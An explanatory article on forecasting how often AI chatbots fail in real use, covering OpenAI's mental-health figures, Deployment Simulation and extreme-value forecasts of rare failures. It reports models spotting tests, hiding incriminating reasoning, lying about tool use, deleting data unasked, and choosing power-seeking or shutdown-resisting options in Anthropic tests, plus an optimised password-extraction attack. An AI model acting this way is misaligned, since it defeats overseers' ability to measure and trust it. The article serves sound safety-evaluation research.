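OpenAI's announcement is consistent with every row, though the values in the last column differ by a factor of 100 from top to bottom. A regulator would probably want to know which row is closest to the truth.

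The test scores can't fill the gap, because OpenAI chose test conversations that models were likely to get wrong. The new model was 91% compliant on the suicide and self-harm tests, and a 9% failure rate would mean 900,000 bad responses a week among those 10 million. But OpenAI says in an addendum to GPT-5's system card, which describes the model's safety tests, that the error rates are not representative of average use. The real rate is probably well below 9%, though it is unclear how far below.

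Absolute rates are hard to measure. Undark (2025) describes a study in which OpenAI examined nearly 1.6 million ChatGPT messages and found that about 2% involved relationships and personal reflection. If 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, a sample of that size would contain about 800 such messages. If 1% of the responses to them were bad, the sample would contain only about 8 bad responses, and another sample of the same size could easily contain 4 or 12.

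That can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI could hardly have estimated a 65% fall without estimating how often the model failed before and after the update. It could have published both figures as rough estimates, as it did with the 0.07% and 0.15%. OpenAI is being sued over these conversations, so it may have other reasons to publish only the percentage cut.

### Do the later results fill the gap?

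In its system card for GPT-5.1, which replaced the October model, OpenAI separates "online measurements", which come from real use, from tests on conversations closer to a worst case. On the tests for psychosis and mania, GPT-5.1's faster version did slightly worse than the October model. In real use it seemed to do slightly better, but with low statistical confidence. This suggests that a worse test score need not mean more failures among users. But OpenAI gave only the direction of the change in real use, so the card doesn't help to choose a row in the table.

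In May 2026, OpenAI reported that safe responses in long test conversations had risen by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. Across several conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model at the time, rose by 39% and 52% respectively. These percentages measure the rise in safe responses, whereas the October 2025 figures measured the fall in bad ones. The same rise in safe responses can mean a large or small fall in bad ones, depending on the starting rate, which OpenAI did not give. If safe responses rise by half from 60% to 90%, bad responses fall from 40% to 10%, and the number of such conversations could quadruple before the total number of bad responses returned to its earlier level. If safe responses rise by half from 20% to 30%, bad responses fall only from 80% to 70%, and about 14% more conversations would cancel the gain.

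OpenAI's next set of tests, presented in *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), covers everyday conversations as well as emergencies. More than 80 licensed experts helped to design it. Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental* explains that the benchmark contains 1,215 synthetic conversations, 28.3% of them emergencies, and that the mix of topics does not match how often they come up in ChatGPT. Each response earns or loses points for particular behaviours. Such a score allows a fairer comparison between models, but it can't be multiplied by a number of users to estimate a total.

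In October 2026, Digital Trends reported OpenAI's claim that its newer models followed its safety policies in roughly 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. The failure rate thus fell from 14% to about 1%, so the break-even growth, meaning the increase in use that would leave total failures unchanged, is about 14-fold. Because the 99% is rounded, the break-even growth could be about 9-fold if the true figure is 98.5%, or 28-fold if it is 99.5%.

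Transluce, an independent nonprofit that studies the behaviour of AI models, also found large improvements. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 77 versions of AI models and users in crisis. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o and two other older models. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic scanned real chats and sent Transluce anonymised patterns from them to make the simulated users more realistic. But Transluce designed many of its 157 simulated users as difficult edge cases, so the 2% to 36% figures are not failure rates among real users either.

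The later evidence makes it much more credible that ChatGPT's failure rate has fallen, because an outside group found the same pattern with its own tests. It does not reduce the uncertainty about the rate in real use.

### Would these users be in distress anyway?

The 1.2 million figure measures how many people are exposed to a possible bad response, not how many ChatGPT harms. Most of these people would probably be in distress whether or not ChatGPT existed. OpenAI says that emotional distress is present in every society, so a growing user base will include people who experience it. Even if ChatGPT responded perfectly every time, 0.15% of its weekly users might still talk to it about suicide. These users are also likely to be unusually vulnerable to a bad response.

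This is a good reason not to describe the 1.2 million as victims, but a bad response can still hurt somebody who was already in distress, and a good one can help. Suppose that 10,000 of the 1.2 million would need emergency care in the next month if they had never used ChatGPT. Good responses lead 600 of them to get help in time, and bad responses push 200 other people into a crisis. Then 9,600 people need emergency care, 400 fewer than without ChatGPT, although it has harmed 200. If bad responses pushed 2,000 people into a crisis instead, 11,400 would need emergency care, 1,400 more than without ChatGPT, and OpenAI would still report the same 0.15%.

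Some harm may also come from responses that look compliant. In NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT*, Laura Reiley describes how her 29-year-old daughter confided in the chatbot for months before she died by suicide in February 2025. ChatGPT recommended a crisis line and professional help, as OpenAI trains its models to do. Reiley believes that without the chatbot, her daughter would probably have told her friends, her therapist or her parents more. She could be right, but nobody can observe what her daughter would have done. Other users may have nobody they would tell, and for them the chatbot might be a first step towards help.

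The lawsuits against OpenAI depend partly on the same question, though their claims are so far only allegations. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to take his own life. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that OpenAI denies this and attributes any harm to his misuse of the product. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) reports on a complaint filed in October 2026, in which the family of a 15-year-old alleges that he was healthy and had no history of mental health problems before he used ChatGPT. If a court accepted that claim, it would count against the idea that he would have been in distress anyway.

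A California court has combined several of the mental health cases into a single proceeding. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes separate suits that eight state attorneys general announced in one day, accusing the company of various illegal activities. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published on 1 December 2026, treats it as an open question whether the law can hold the company responsible. The number of lawsuits is a poor measure of total harm because a family has to find the chat logs and a lawyer before it can sue, and filing a claim does not establish what caused a death.

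Mills Rodrigo (2026) notes in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* that it is hard to establish a causal link between being in distress and seeking help from a chatbot. Comparing users with non-users would not settle the matter, because people already struggling may be more likely to turn to a chatbot. The gradual release of a safer model would allow a better comparison. OpenAI could give the model to a random half of users a few weeks before the rest, and researchers could then compare how many consenting users in each group later needed emergency care. This would show how much harm the safer model prevents compared with the old one. Finding out whether people are better off with or without a chatbot would take a different study, in which some volunteers agreed not to use one.

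Either study would need about 1.6 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference if 1 in 1,000 people needed emergency care during the study and bad responses raised that rate by a tenth. Each group would be larger than the 1.2 million people a week in OpenAI's original estimate, so even OpenAI would have to recruit for many weeks or measure a more common outcome, such as whether people contacted a helpline.

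## How well can failure rates in ordinary use be predicted before release?

A developer has to decide whether to release a model before the public has used it, so the failure rate p in ordinary use can only be a forecast. Developers run many safety tests before a release, but the failure rate from a typical test can't simply be multiplied by the expected number of interactions to predict the number of failures.

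### Why safety tests give the wrong rate

Like OpenAI's mental-health tests, most safety tests use prompts that models are likely to get wrong. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, for instance, are real ChatGPT conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. A June 2026 paper by OpenAI researchers, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, gives failure rates both on these prompts and in ordinary use for GPT-5.4 Thinking, a model that OpenAI released in March 2026:

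| Kind of failure | Failure rate on hard prompts | Failures per 100,000 turns in ordinary use | Ratio of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 330 |
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | 1,230 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 61 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 3.7 | 350 |
| Help with non-violent crime | 0.0% | 11.4 | None |

The ratio of the failure rate in tests to the failure rate in use varies about twentyfold, so a developer cannot predict the rate in use by dividing every test score by the same number. No ratio would correct the score for non-violent crime, because the model passed those tests and still failed in use. Test scores were also much higher for graphic violence than for sexual content, although sexual content was eight times as common in real conversations.

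A test also covers only failures that somebody has thought of. When OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the model sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. OpenAI, which calls this behavior calculator hacking, wasn't tracking it at the time.

Models can often recognise tests, too. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read records of its own work and classify each as a test or as real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the records from each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of the records from real use, and seems to have relied mostly on obvious cues such as exam-style questions. This matters if a model behaves better when it suspects a test, and OpenAI says that such awareness has already influenced the results of some behaviour tests. The problem may be growing. Transformer, an AI publication, reported in September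 2026 that GPT-6 Astra voiced much more awareness of being evaluated than its predecessor, and that the independent evaluator Apollo Research thought this undermined its tests of the model.

### How Deployment Simulation works

Williams and colleagues propose replaying old conversations with the new model, a method they call Deployment Simulation. It has five steps:

1. The researchers remove identifying information from recent conversations with the current model, pick user messages at random, and keep each conversation up to that message.
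2. The new model writes the next reply, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list and write grading instructions for each kind, which they then freeze. An AI grader applies the instructions, and the share of replies it flags is the forecast.
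5. After release, the same grader applies the same instructions to the new model's real replies, and the researchers compare the two rates.

For example, if someone asked GPT-5.2 three questions about a dispute with a landlord, the simulation might keep the questions and the first two answers, and have GPT-5.4 answer the third. The resulting failure rate is per turn, meaning one reply to one user message. If every turn is equally risky, a ten-turn conversation is roughly ten times as likely to contain a failure as a single turn.

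Keeping the grader's instructions fixed prevents a change in grading standards from looking like a forecasting success or failure, but the grader can still be wrong. If it flags harmless replies, it will inflate both the forecast and the observed rate, which may then agree closely even though both are too high.

Because the conversations are real, the model has little reason to suspect a test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated records as tests, almost the same share as for real use. Its mentions of being tested were also slightly rarer in the simulation than in real use. One reply in the comments on a forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* attributes this difference to tool errors and other surprises, which can make a model suspicious and seem to be rarer in the simulation.

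### How accurate were the forecasts?

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason in writing before they answer. It tracked 20 kinds of failure. Eleven were forbidden content, such as hate speech, and nine were misconduct by the model, such as claiming to have finished work that it had not done. The researchers made their forecasts for the first three releases in retrospect, but froze those for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates.

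According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000 turns, a forecast with that error would be either 15 or about 6.7.

The simulation was also good at predicting whether a failure would become more or less common. The real rate of a kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases in only 13 cases, nine of them retrospective. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%) and the hard prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where no model failed any of the prompts, so they predicted no change. When the model's misconduct is included, which the hard prompts don't cover, the simulation was right 84% of the time.

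Hard prompts are a weak baseline, though, because nobody designed them to forecast rates. A simpler forecast is that the new model will fail as often as the old one. The simulation was more accurate than this for 11 of the 20 kinds of failure, but its average score was no better. A simulation with no real advantage would do at least this well about two times in three (p-value 0.66). The published rates for GPT-5.4 give a median error of about 1.5 for both forecasts.

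The score gives most weight to common failures, so a few categories can decide the result. The simulation would have come out slightly ahead if the fabricated-facts category had been excluded. That category may be less reliable, because OpenAI has since said that its grader for fabricated facts is less precise than others. But excluding a category after seeing the result can bias the conclusion.

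Williams and colleagues point out that GPT-5.4 behaved much like GPT-5.2 in many respects, which makes the assumption of no change look good. Among the 11 kinds of failure whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation's prediction was closer than that assumption for 8. Their point is fair, but the comparison slightly favors the simulation. The researchers chose those 11 by their outcomes, which nobody knows before release, and the assumption of no change is wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 for all of them by definition.

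Another limitation is that the final forecasts for GPT-5.4 were made after its release. The researchers registered a first set in early March, before the release, but replaced it in April with a set from a more realistic simulation, still without having seen the real rates. The first set didn't clearly beat either the assumption of no change (p-value 0.64) or the hard prompts (0.13). The researchers disclose all of this, along with two errors they found and corrected after seeing the results. Both corrections made their method look worse. The study gives good evidence that replaying real conversations produces rates of about the right size, but much weaker evidence that it beats assuming no change.

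### What a wrong rate does to the total

An error in p carries straight through to the total. The table below applies the published rates to an assumed 10 million turns.

| Kind of failure | GPT-5.2, observed per 100,000 turns | GPT-5.4, forecast per 100,000 | GPT-5.4, observed per 100,000 | Forecast failures in 10 million turns | Failures at the observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 19,820 | 20,680 |
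| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 170 | 3,520 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 12,720 | 32,230 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 1,060 | 3,210 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | 9,210 | 11,020 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1,590 | 1,590 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 | 550 | 370 |

The first two rows show the method at its best and worst. Lying about tools, which includes inventing search results, became about three times as common with GPT-5.4, and the forecast was within 5% of the observed rate. Assuming no change would have given a forecast of 6,500 cases rather than about 20,000. For calculator hacking, the method forecast 170 cases, but the observed rate corresponds to 3,520, about 21 times as many. Assuming no change would have given a closer forecast of 1,100.

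Sampling error can't explain that underestimate. The forecast came from roughly 200,000 conversations. A rate of 35.2 per 100,000 would have produced about 70 cases among them, but the graders flagged only about three. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated setting and the real product. They suspect the main cause was generating the replies through a different system from the one that serves users, a problem they say they have since fixed.

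The large error in predicting calculator hacking matters fairly little, because few people are harmed when a chatbot does a sum in an odd way. If a forecast for self-harm were wrong by the same factor, there would be more than 11,000 bad replies where 550 had been predicted.

All five forecasts for GPT-5.4 that missed by more than a factor of two were too low, so these errors don't cancel out when a developer adds up its failures. Across the 11 kinds of forbidden content, the forecasts total 222 flags per 100,000 turns, but the graders found 312 (a reply may count under more than one kind).

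Forecast error also makes the break-even growth uncertain. If a developer forecasts that a new model will halve a failure rate, the break-even growth is 2 times. If that forecast is off by a factor of 1.5, the true figure could be as low as 1.33 times or as high as 3 times. About half of all forecasts are off by more than a factor of 1.5.

The study also reports absolute failure rates from real use, which OpenAI's mental-health announcement lacked. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe help with self-harm in 3.7 of every 100,000 turns. OpenAI had estimated in October 2025 that about 50 in 100,000 messages showed signs of suicidal thoughts. Together, the figures would imply a bad reply to about 7% of those messages. This is a very rough guide, because the two figures come from different models, users and definitions of failure, and because the event is so rare that a few false alarms could account for much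 of the 3.7.

### Which conversations did the study leave out?

The researchers used only ChatGPT conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, Temporary Chats, conversations with attached files, and all traffic from other companies' products through OpenAI's programming interface (API). The main study also excluded Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. If a clinic built the medication assistant from the earlier examples on the API, its conversations would not count towards the forecast, and neither would a ChatGPT conversation in which someone uploaded a photograph of a prescription. People may also choose Temporary Chats for their most sensitive questions, and the study does not show whether models fail more often there.

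OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure failures rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, which would still mean 50 failures in 10 million turns. The search for new kinds of misbehaviour is less sensitive. An audit of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kinds. Even if the audit detects anything that appears at least ten times, it can only rule out new kinds that occur in more than about 2.9 of every 100,000 turns. A new failure just below that rate would occur about 286 times in 10 million turns. In retrospect, the audit would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 came out, which is encouraging, but that is a single, fairly common failure that the researchers already knew about.

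### Agents that use tools

Replaying a chat is easier than replaying an agent's work. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read files, change them or contact other computers, and the files will have changed since the original task. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could also cause the harm the researchers want to predict.

Williams and colleagues had another AI model simulate the tools' responses. They gave it the record of the original task, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. They used about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI staff. To check realism, they had GPT-5.4 try to pick the real record from pairs of one real and one simulated record. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them. A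 rate of 50% would mean GPT-5.4 could not tell them apart.

This shows that the simulation looks right to another model, not that it produces the right failure rates. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own tasks, the failure rates were, in OpenAI's words, "just about, within error bars" of the real ones. OpenAI's staff are also an unusual group of users, and they may ask a coding agent for very different things than customers do.

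A later result suggests that the agent forecasts have some predictive value. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the simulation predicted that seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, would be more frequent with GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitoring of real use inside OpenAI showed an increase of similar size.

OpenAI forecast fewer flags for serious misbehaviour from its next model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which Astra received about 53% fewer such flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. If that held in real use, the total number of flags would rise only if use grew more than about 2.1 times. But the grader judges misbehaviour from the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely to write incriminating things there, so some of the fall could come from misbehaviour that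 has become harder to see. OpenAI cautions against treating the result as a direct measure of safety among outside users.

### Has OpenAI kept checking its forecasts?

OpenAI now publishes these forecasts with new models. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) estimated that 56 of every 100,000 turns by the model would break the harassment policy. In July, OpenAI wrote that it could not fairly compare its GPT-5.5 forecasts with real use because it had changed the simulation too much in the meantime.

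The July forecast for harassment by GPT-5.6 Sol was 8.6 per 100,000 turns, 85% below the figure in the earlier document. Most of this apparent fall must come from changes in how OpenAI measures harassment, because OpenAI found no significant difference in harassment between the two models when it ran both through the same simulation.

The July document reports a check of the simulation itself, in which OpenAI had GPT-5.5 replay its own conversations. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misconduct. These figures exclude any error from changes in what people ask, because the conversations were the same.

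The April figure also describes the model without the filters and other safeguards around it, so OpenAI expected the real rate to be lower. Such a rate is useful for comparing models, but it overstates the residual risk.

### Could outsiders make the same forecasts?

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's logs, but they can replay public conversations, such as those in WildChat, a collection of a million chats from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to older OpenAI models and agreed to have their conversations published. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these chats with each of three models. The predicted failure rates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 using recent private conversations. Replaying WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would get 50%.

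Individual predictions vary widely around these averages. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five models and found that 95% of predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. If the true total were 1,000 failures, an outsider's estimate could easily be 100 or 10,000. The errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of failure most closely tied to agents and tools, such as lying about tools, than for the other kinds. About two-thirds of the replayed conversations had at most two user messages, and WildChat dates from before most people used chatbots for long tasks with tools.

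Outsiders also can't usually read a model's private reasoning, which the graders use to detect deception. Without it, the average error for misconduct in the main study rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but this difference could be due to chance.

WildChat may be more useful for comparing companies. Sheahan and Carroll used it to rank 15 models from four developers. Their ranking agreed almost perfectly with one based on Petri, Anthropic's testing tool, for the 11 models that appeared in both. The judge was an OpenAI model, so its scores may have been biased towards OpenAI's models. A ranking also doesn't show how often each model fails, and even the best one may fail often.

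The main obstacle to independent checking is that outsiders can make a forecast but can't find out whether it came true. Nearly all the evidence for the method therefore comes from OpenAI, which sells the models. Press coverage such as The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail before launch* describes the results and their limits but doesn't test them. If an auditor could run the frozen graders on OpenAI's logs under a confidentiality agreement, the forecasts could be checked without making the conversations public.

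### What if the new model changes how people use it?

The replayed conversations come from people talking to the old model, and users may bring different requests to the new one. Williams and colleagues measured this effect by having GPT-5.4 reply to messages from its own users and from GPT-5.2's users. With a perfect simulation of the setting, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. So the change in conversations mattered less than the flaws in the simulation, at least between two models that people used in similar ways.

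Failure rates also drift while a model is in use. For the typical kind of failure, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than it changed between one model and the next. Updates to the instructions that OpenAI gives its models may explain some of this. So a forecast for the first two weeks after release is weak evidence about the rest of the year. Williams and colleagues suggest using the most recent conversations available, and they warn that their results are little evidence of what happens when a new model can do very different things.

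Suppose that 95% of turns are ordinary chat, with 20 failures per 100,000 turns, and 5% are agent tasks, with 400 failures per 100,000. The average is 39 per 100,000. Now suppose a new model is so much better at agent tasks that their share grows to 20% of turns. The average would be 96 per 100,000, even if the simulation had predicted both failure rates perfectly. If the developer published the two rates separately, others could recalculate the average as the mix changed.

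Deployment Simulation also doesn't forecast N. ChatGPT's recent growth shows how quickly N can change, and the qualities that attract new tasks may also attract new users, so errors in the task mix and in N can compound. In this example, a developer that expected 10 million turns at the old mix would forecast 3,900 failures. If use doubled while agent tasks grew to 20% of turns, there would be 19,200 failures, nearly five times as many, even if the simulation had no errors. The total could also be lower than forecast, for instance if a cheaper rival took the agent tasks away.

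## What can be said about failures too rare to appear in tests?

Replaying old conversations cannot measure failures rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, and most safety tests are much smaller than OpenAI's replay. Many serious failures therefore never appear in tests. Their rate may still be above zero, but a test with no failures puts an upper limit on it. By the rule of three, if n independent tests produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence.

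As before, the chance that all n tests pass is (1 − p)^n, where p is the failure rate. The limit is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n.

A clean run of 10,000 tests is therefore compatible with up to 300 failures per million interactions. For an assistant that handles 10 million conversations a day, the limits are:

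| Tests without a failure | Upper limit on failures per million | Upper limit on failures per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 30 | 300 |
| 3 million | 1 | 10 |

The true failure rate may be far below the limit, but passing every test is weak evidence that it is. A model that fails in 100 of every million conversations has about a 37% chance of passing 10,000 tests in a row, and would then fail 1,000 times a day at 10 million conversations a day. Two models that pass the same number of tests without a failure have the same limit, even if one fails a hundred times as often as the other. If a developer's old and new models both passed every test, the developer can't work out a break-even growth, because the tests haven't measured any fall in the failure rate.

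The rule also assumes that the tests resemble real use, that the grader catches every failure and that the tests are independent. If the grader misses half of the failures, the limit doubles. If the 10,000 tests are 100 prompts run 100 times each, and a bad prompt fails every time, there are only 100 independent tests, and the developer can conclude only that fewer than 3% of prompts are bad.

No realistic number of tests is enough for the most dangerous failures. To be 95% confident that a failure rate is below 1 in 100 trillion, a developer would need to run about 300 trillion tests without a failure.

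### How close did the model come to failing?

A test that records only pass or fail discards useful information, because some passes are closer to failure than others. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) describes the general problem, which it calls low probability estimation. When a failure is much rarer than 1 in n, n random tests will almost always find no failures, whether the true rate is 1 in 10 billion or a billion times smaller.

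"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" compares ways to estimate the chance of such failures in very small language models, where a "failure" meant that the model's top choice was one particular token. The true probabilities, between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, came from running about 4.3 billion random inputs, while each estimation method was limited to about 65,000 runs of the model. One approach, importance sampling, searches for inputs that cause the rare output and corrects the estimate for having searched. Another fits a statistical distribution to the model's internal numbers and extends it to the rare cases. Both were more accurate than random testing, and importance sampling was usually the more accurate of the two. But importance sampling can fail when the search finds no examples, and the random strings of tokens used as inputs are very unlike what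 people type into a chatbot.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a 2025 paper by researchers at Anthropic, Mila and UC Berkeley, extrapolates to rare failures in full-sized chatbots. A chatbot can reply differently each time it receives the same query. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that a reply to it shows the behaviour in question. For example, if a model refuses a dangerous request 9,999 times out of 10,000, the request has an elicitation probability of 0.0001, and a single test would almost certainly produce a refusal.

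Researchers can measure the elicitation probability of every query in a test set, meaning the chance that the query produces the failure, and examine the highest values. The highest value is usually higher in a larger set. If it rises in a regular way as the set grows, a small test set can be used to forecast the highest value among the many more queries a deployed model will receive.

To find the regularity, they convert each probability p into a score:

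Score = −log(−log p)

Here log is the natural logarithm. The score rises with p and spreads out the very small probabilities. The researchers then use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs such as the worst flood in a century. It suggests that, for many kinds of data, the highest scores follow a simple pattern. If S is the share of queries that score above a given level, then near the top

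log S = a × score + b

This is a straight line. Its slope, a, is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set.

Let Q be the score that only 1 query in n exceeds. At that score S is 1/n, so

log(1/n) = aQ + b

Since log(1/n) is −log n, solving for Q gives

Q = −(log n + b)/a

The last line of the paper's derivation has log n − b instead, which looks like a sign error. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) uses the version above. The researchers turn the forecast score back into a probability by calculating e^(−e^(−Q)).

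### A worked example

Suppose the top 1 in 100 queries have an elicitation probability of at least 0.0001, and the top 1 in 1,000 at least 0.001. (A real fit uses ten points, but two are enough to draw a line.) The two scores are −2.220 and −1.933, so a is about −8.00 and b about −22.4. For n = 10,000, log n is 9.21 and Q is −1.645, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.6%. The formula as printed in the paper would give 98%, and it would not reproduce the two starting probabilities.

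Writing each probability as a power of ten gives the same forecasts more quickly. Each tenfold increase in n shrinks the exponent by the same proportion, here a quarter.

| Share of queries | Exponent | Elicitation probability | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 | −4 | 0.01% | Measured |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | −3 | 0.1% | Measured |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | −2.25 | 0.6% | Forecast |
| Top 1 in 100,000 | −1.69 | 2% | Forecast |
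| Top 1 in a million | −1.27 | 5% | Forecast |

The method forecasts three measures of risk, including worst-query risk and behaviour frequency. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the queries in a deployment. In this example, it is about 2% for 100,000 queries. Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability is above a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 1%, it is about 1 query in 26,000.

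Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure if the model replies once to each query. It extends the earlier formula for at least one failure to queries with different probabilities:

Aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

If the line in the example held for every query and not just the highest-scoring ones, 100,000 queries would produce about 0.8 failures on average. The aggregate risk, which is the chance of at least one failure, would be about 54%, even though the worst query in a typical set would get a safe reply 98% of the time.

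### Forecasts of dangerous answers and power-seeking

The main experiments concerned requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries about each one. The researchers measured how likely each of four Claude models was to reply with one particular harmful sentence. They could calculate this directly from the model's probabilities, without generating thousands of replies. However, the measure misses harmful answers that are worded differently.

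The straight-line forecasts used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler baseline, which assumes that all the scores follow a bell curve, was off by an average of 2.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 250. The straight-line forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If that percentage and the 1.7 average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average.

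The average error fell from a factor of about 100 with 100 test queries to a factor of about 20 with 1,000. The straight-line forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. This is an advantage in safety work, where a forecast that is too low can make a dangerous model look safe.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled 100 or 500 full replies per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key piece of the dangerous information. Their forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5, compared with about 3 when they assumed that no future query would be worse than the worst one in the test set.

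The researchers also tested behaviour that needs no attacker. They generated about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives a model to make it, say, a sales or medical assistant. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions under each prompt. In each question, one option had the model seek power (41 questions), resist being switched off (33), or copy itself or important information elsewhere (33). The elicitation probability was the chance the model would choose that option.

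For single questions, the forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. Developers most need a forecast when no system prompt in the test set makes the model more likely than not to choose the bad option. In test sets like this, the errors were larger and the gap smaller, at 0.14 for the forecasts and 0.18 for the baseline. When the researchers combined ten questions into one measure, the two methods did about equally well.

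The straight-line method forecast the share of system prompts that would lead the model to choose the bad option to within a factor of about 11, while the baseline was off by a factor of more than 10,000. But a model's answers to invented multiple-choice questions may be weak evidence of what it would do as an agent with real tools.

These deployments were at most 900 times as large as the test set. A forecast from 1,000 tests to 10 billion queries would be for a deployment 10 million times as large as the test set. The researchers think the method would extend to billions of queries, but their experiments can't confirm it.

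### Are ten points enough to fix the line?

Even if the highest scores follow a straight line, ten scores are too few to estimate its slope precisely. By a standard statistical result, the estimate is typically off by about a third. If the scores in the worked example rose 30% faster or slower than the fitted line, the forecast of 2% for the top 1 in 100,000 would become 3.8% or 1.0%. That error is tolerable for many purposes, but it grows as the forecast extends further, and these figures are valid only if the line is straight.

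*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) shows how hard it is to check that assumption. Zhou measured how toxic the replies of four openly available models were and estimated a number that describes the shape of the extreme scores. The number is zero if these scores thin out in the way a straight line requires, positive if very high scores are more common than that, and negative if the scores have a ceiling. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, which left 100 extreme scores, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to change the number by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the estimated change was only 0.009. A standard test of whether the fitted curve matched the data had found no problem in the pilot.

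Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.10 in shape takes about 1,570 extreme scores per model. A line through ten points can still be useful, because the Anthropic method assumes the shape and estimates only the line's position and slope, which takes less data. But ten points are too few to check whether a straight line was the right choice. In Zhou's larger runs, after a transformation that stretched out the scores, the estimated shape was between about 0 and −0.18, which would make a straight line roughly right or somewhat too pessimistic, at least for toxicity.

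Schwarzer and Niekum found another reason for pessimistic forecasts. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as one that occurs about once in 1,000 queries. On a logarithmic scale, the highest score is on average rarer than that, so the fitted line climbs too quickly. With ten points, the forecast is too high on average even when the true pattern is a straight line. This probably helps explain why only 34% of the Anthropic forecasts were too low.

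### Requests that the tests never included

A forecast can also fail because the test set lacks the most dangerous kind of request. Schwarzer and Niekum built an example around a game in which a model must never reveal a password. Most of the prompts were moderately clever attempts to get it, but 0.32% had endings that a computer had optimised to break the model. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, while a deployment of 891 prompts contained about three on average. Those few prompts produced the worst leaks, which the forecast missed even though it described the ordinary prompts well.

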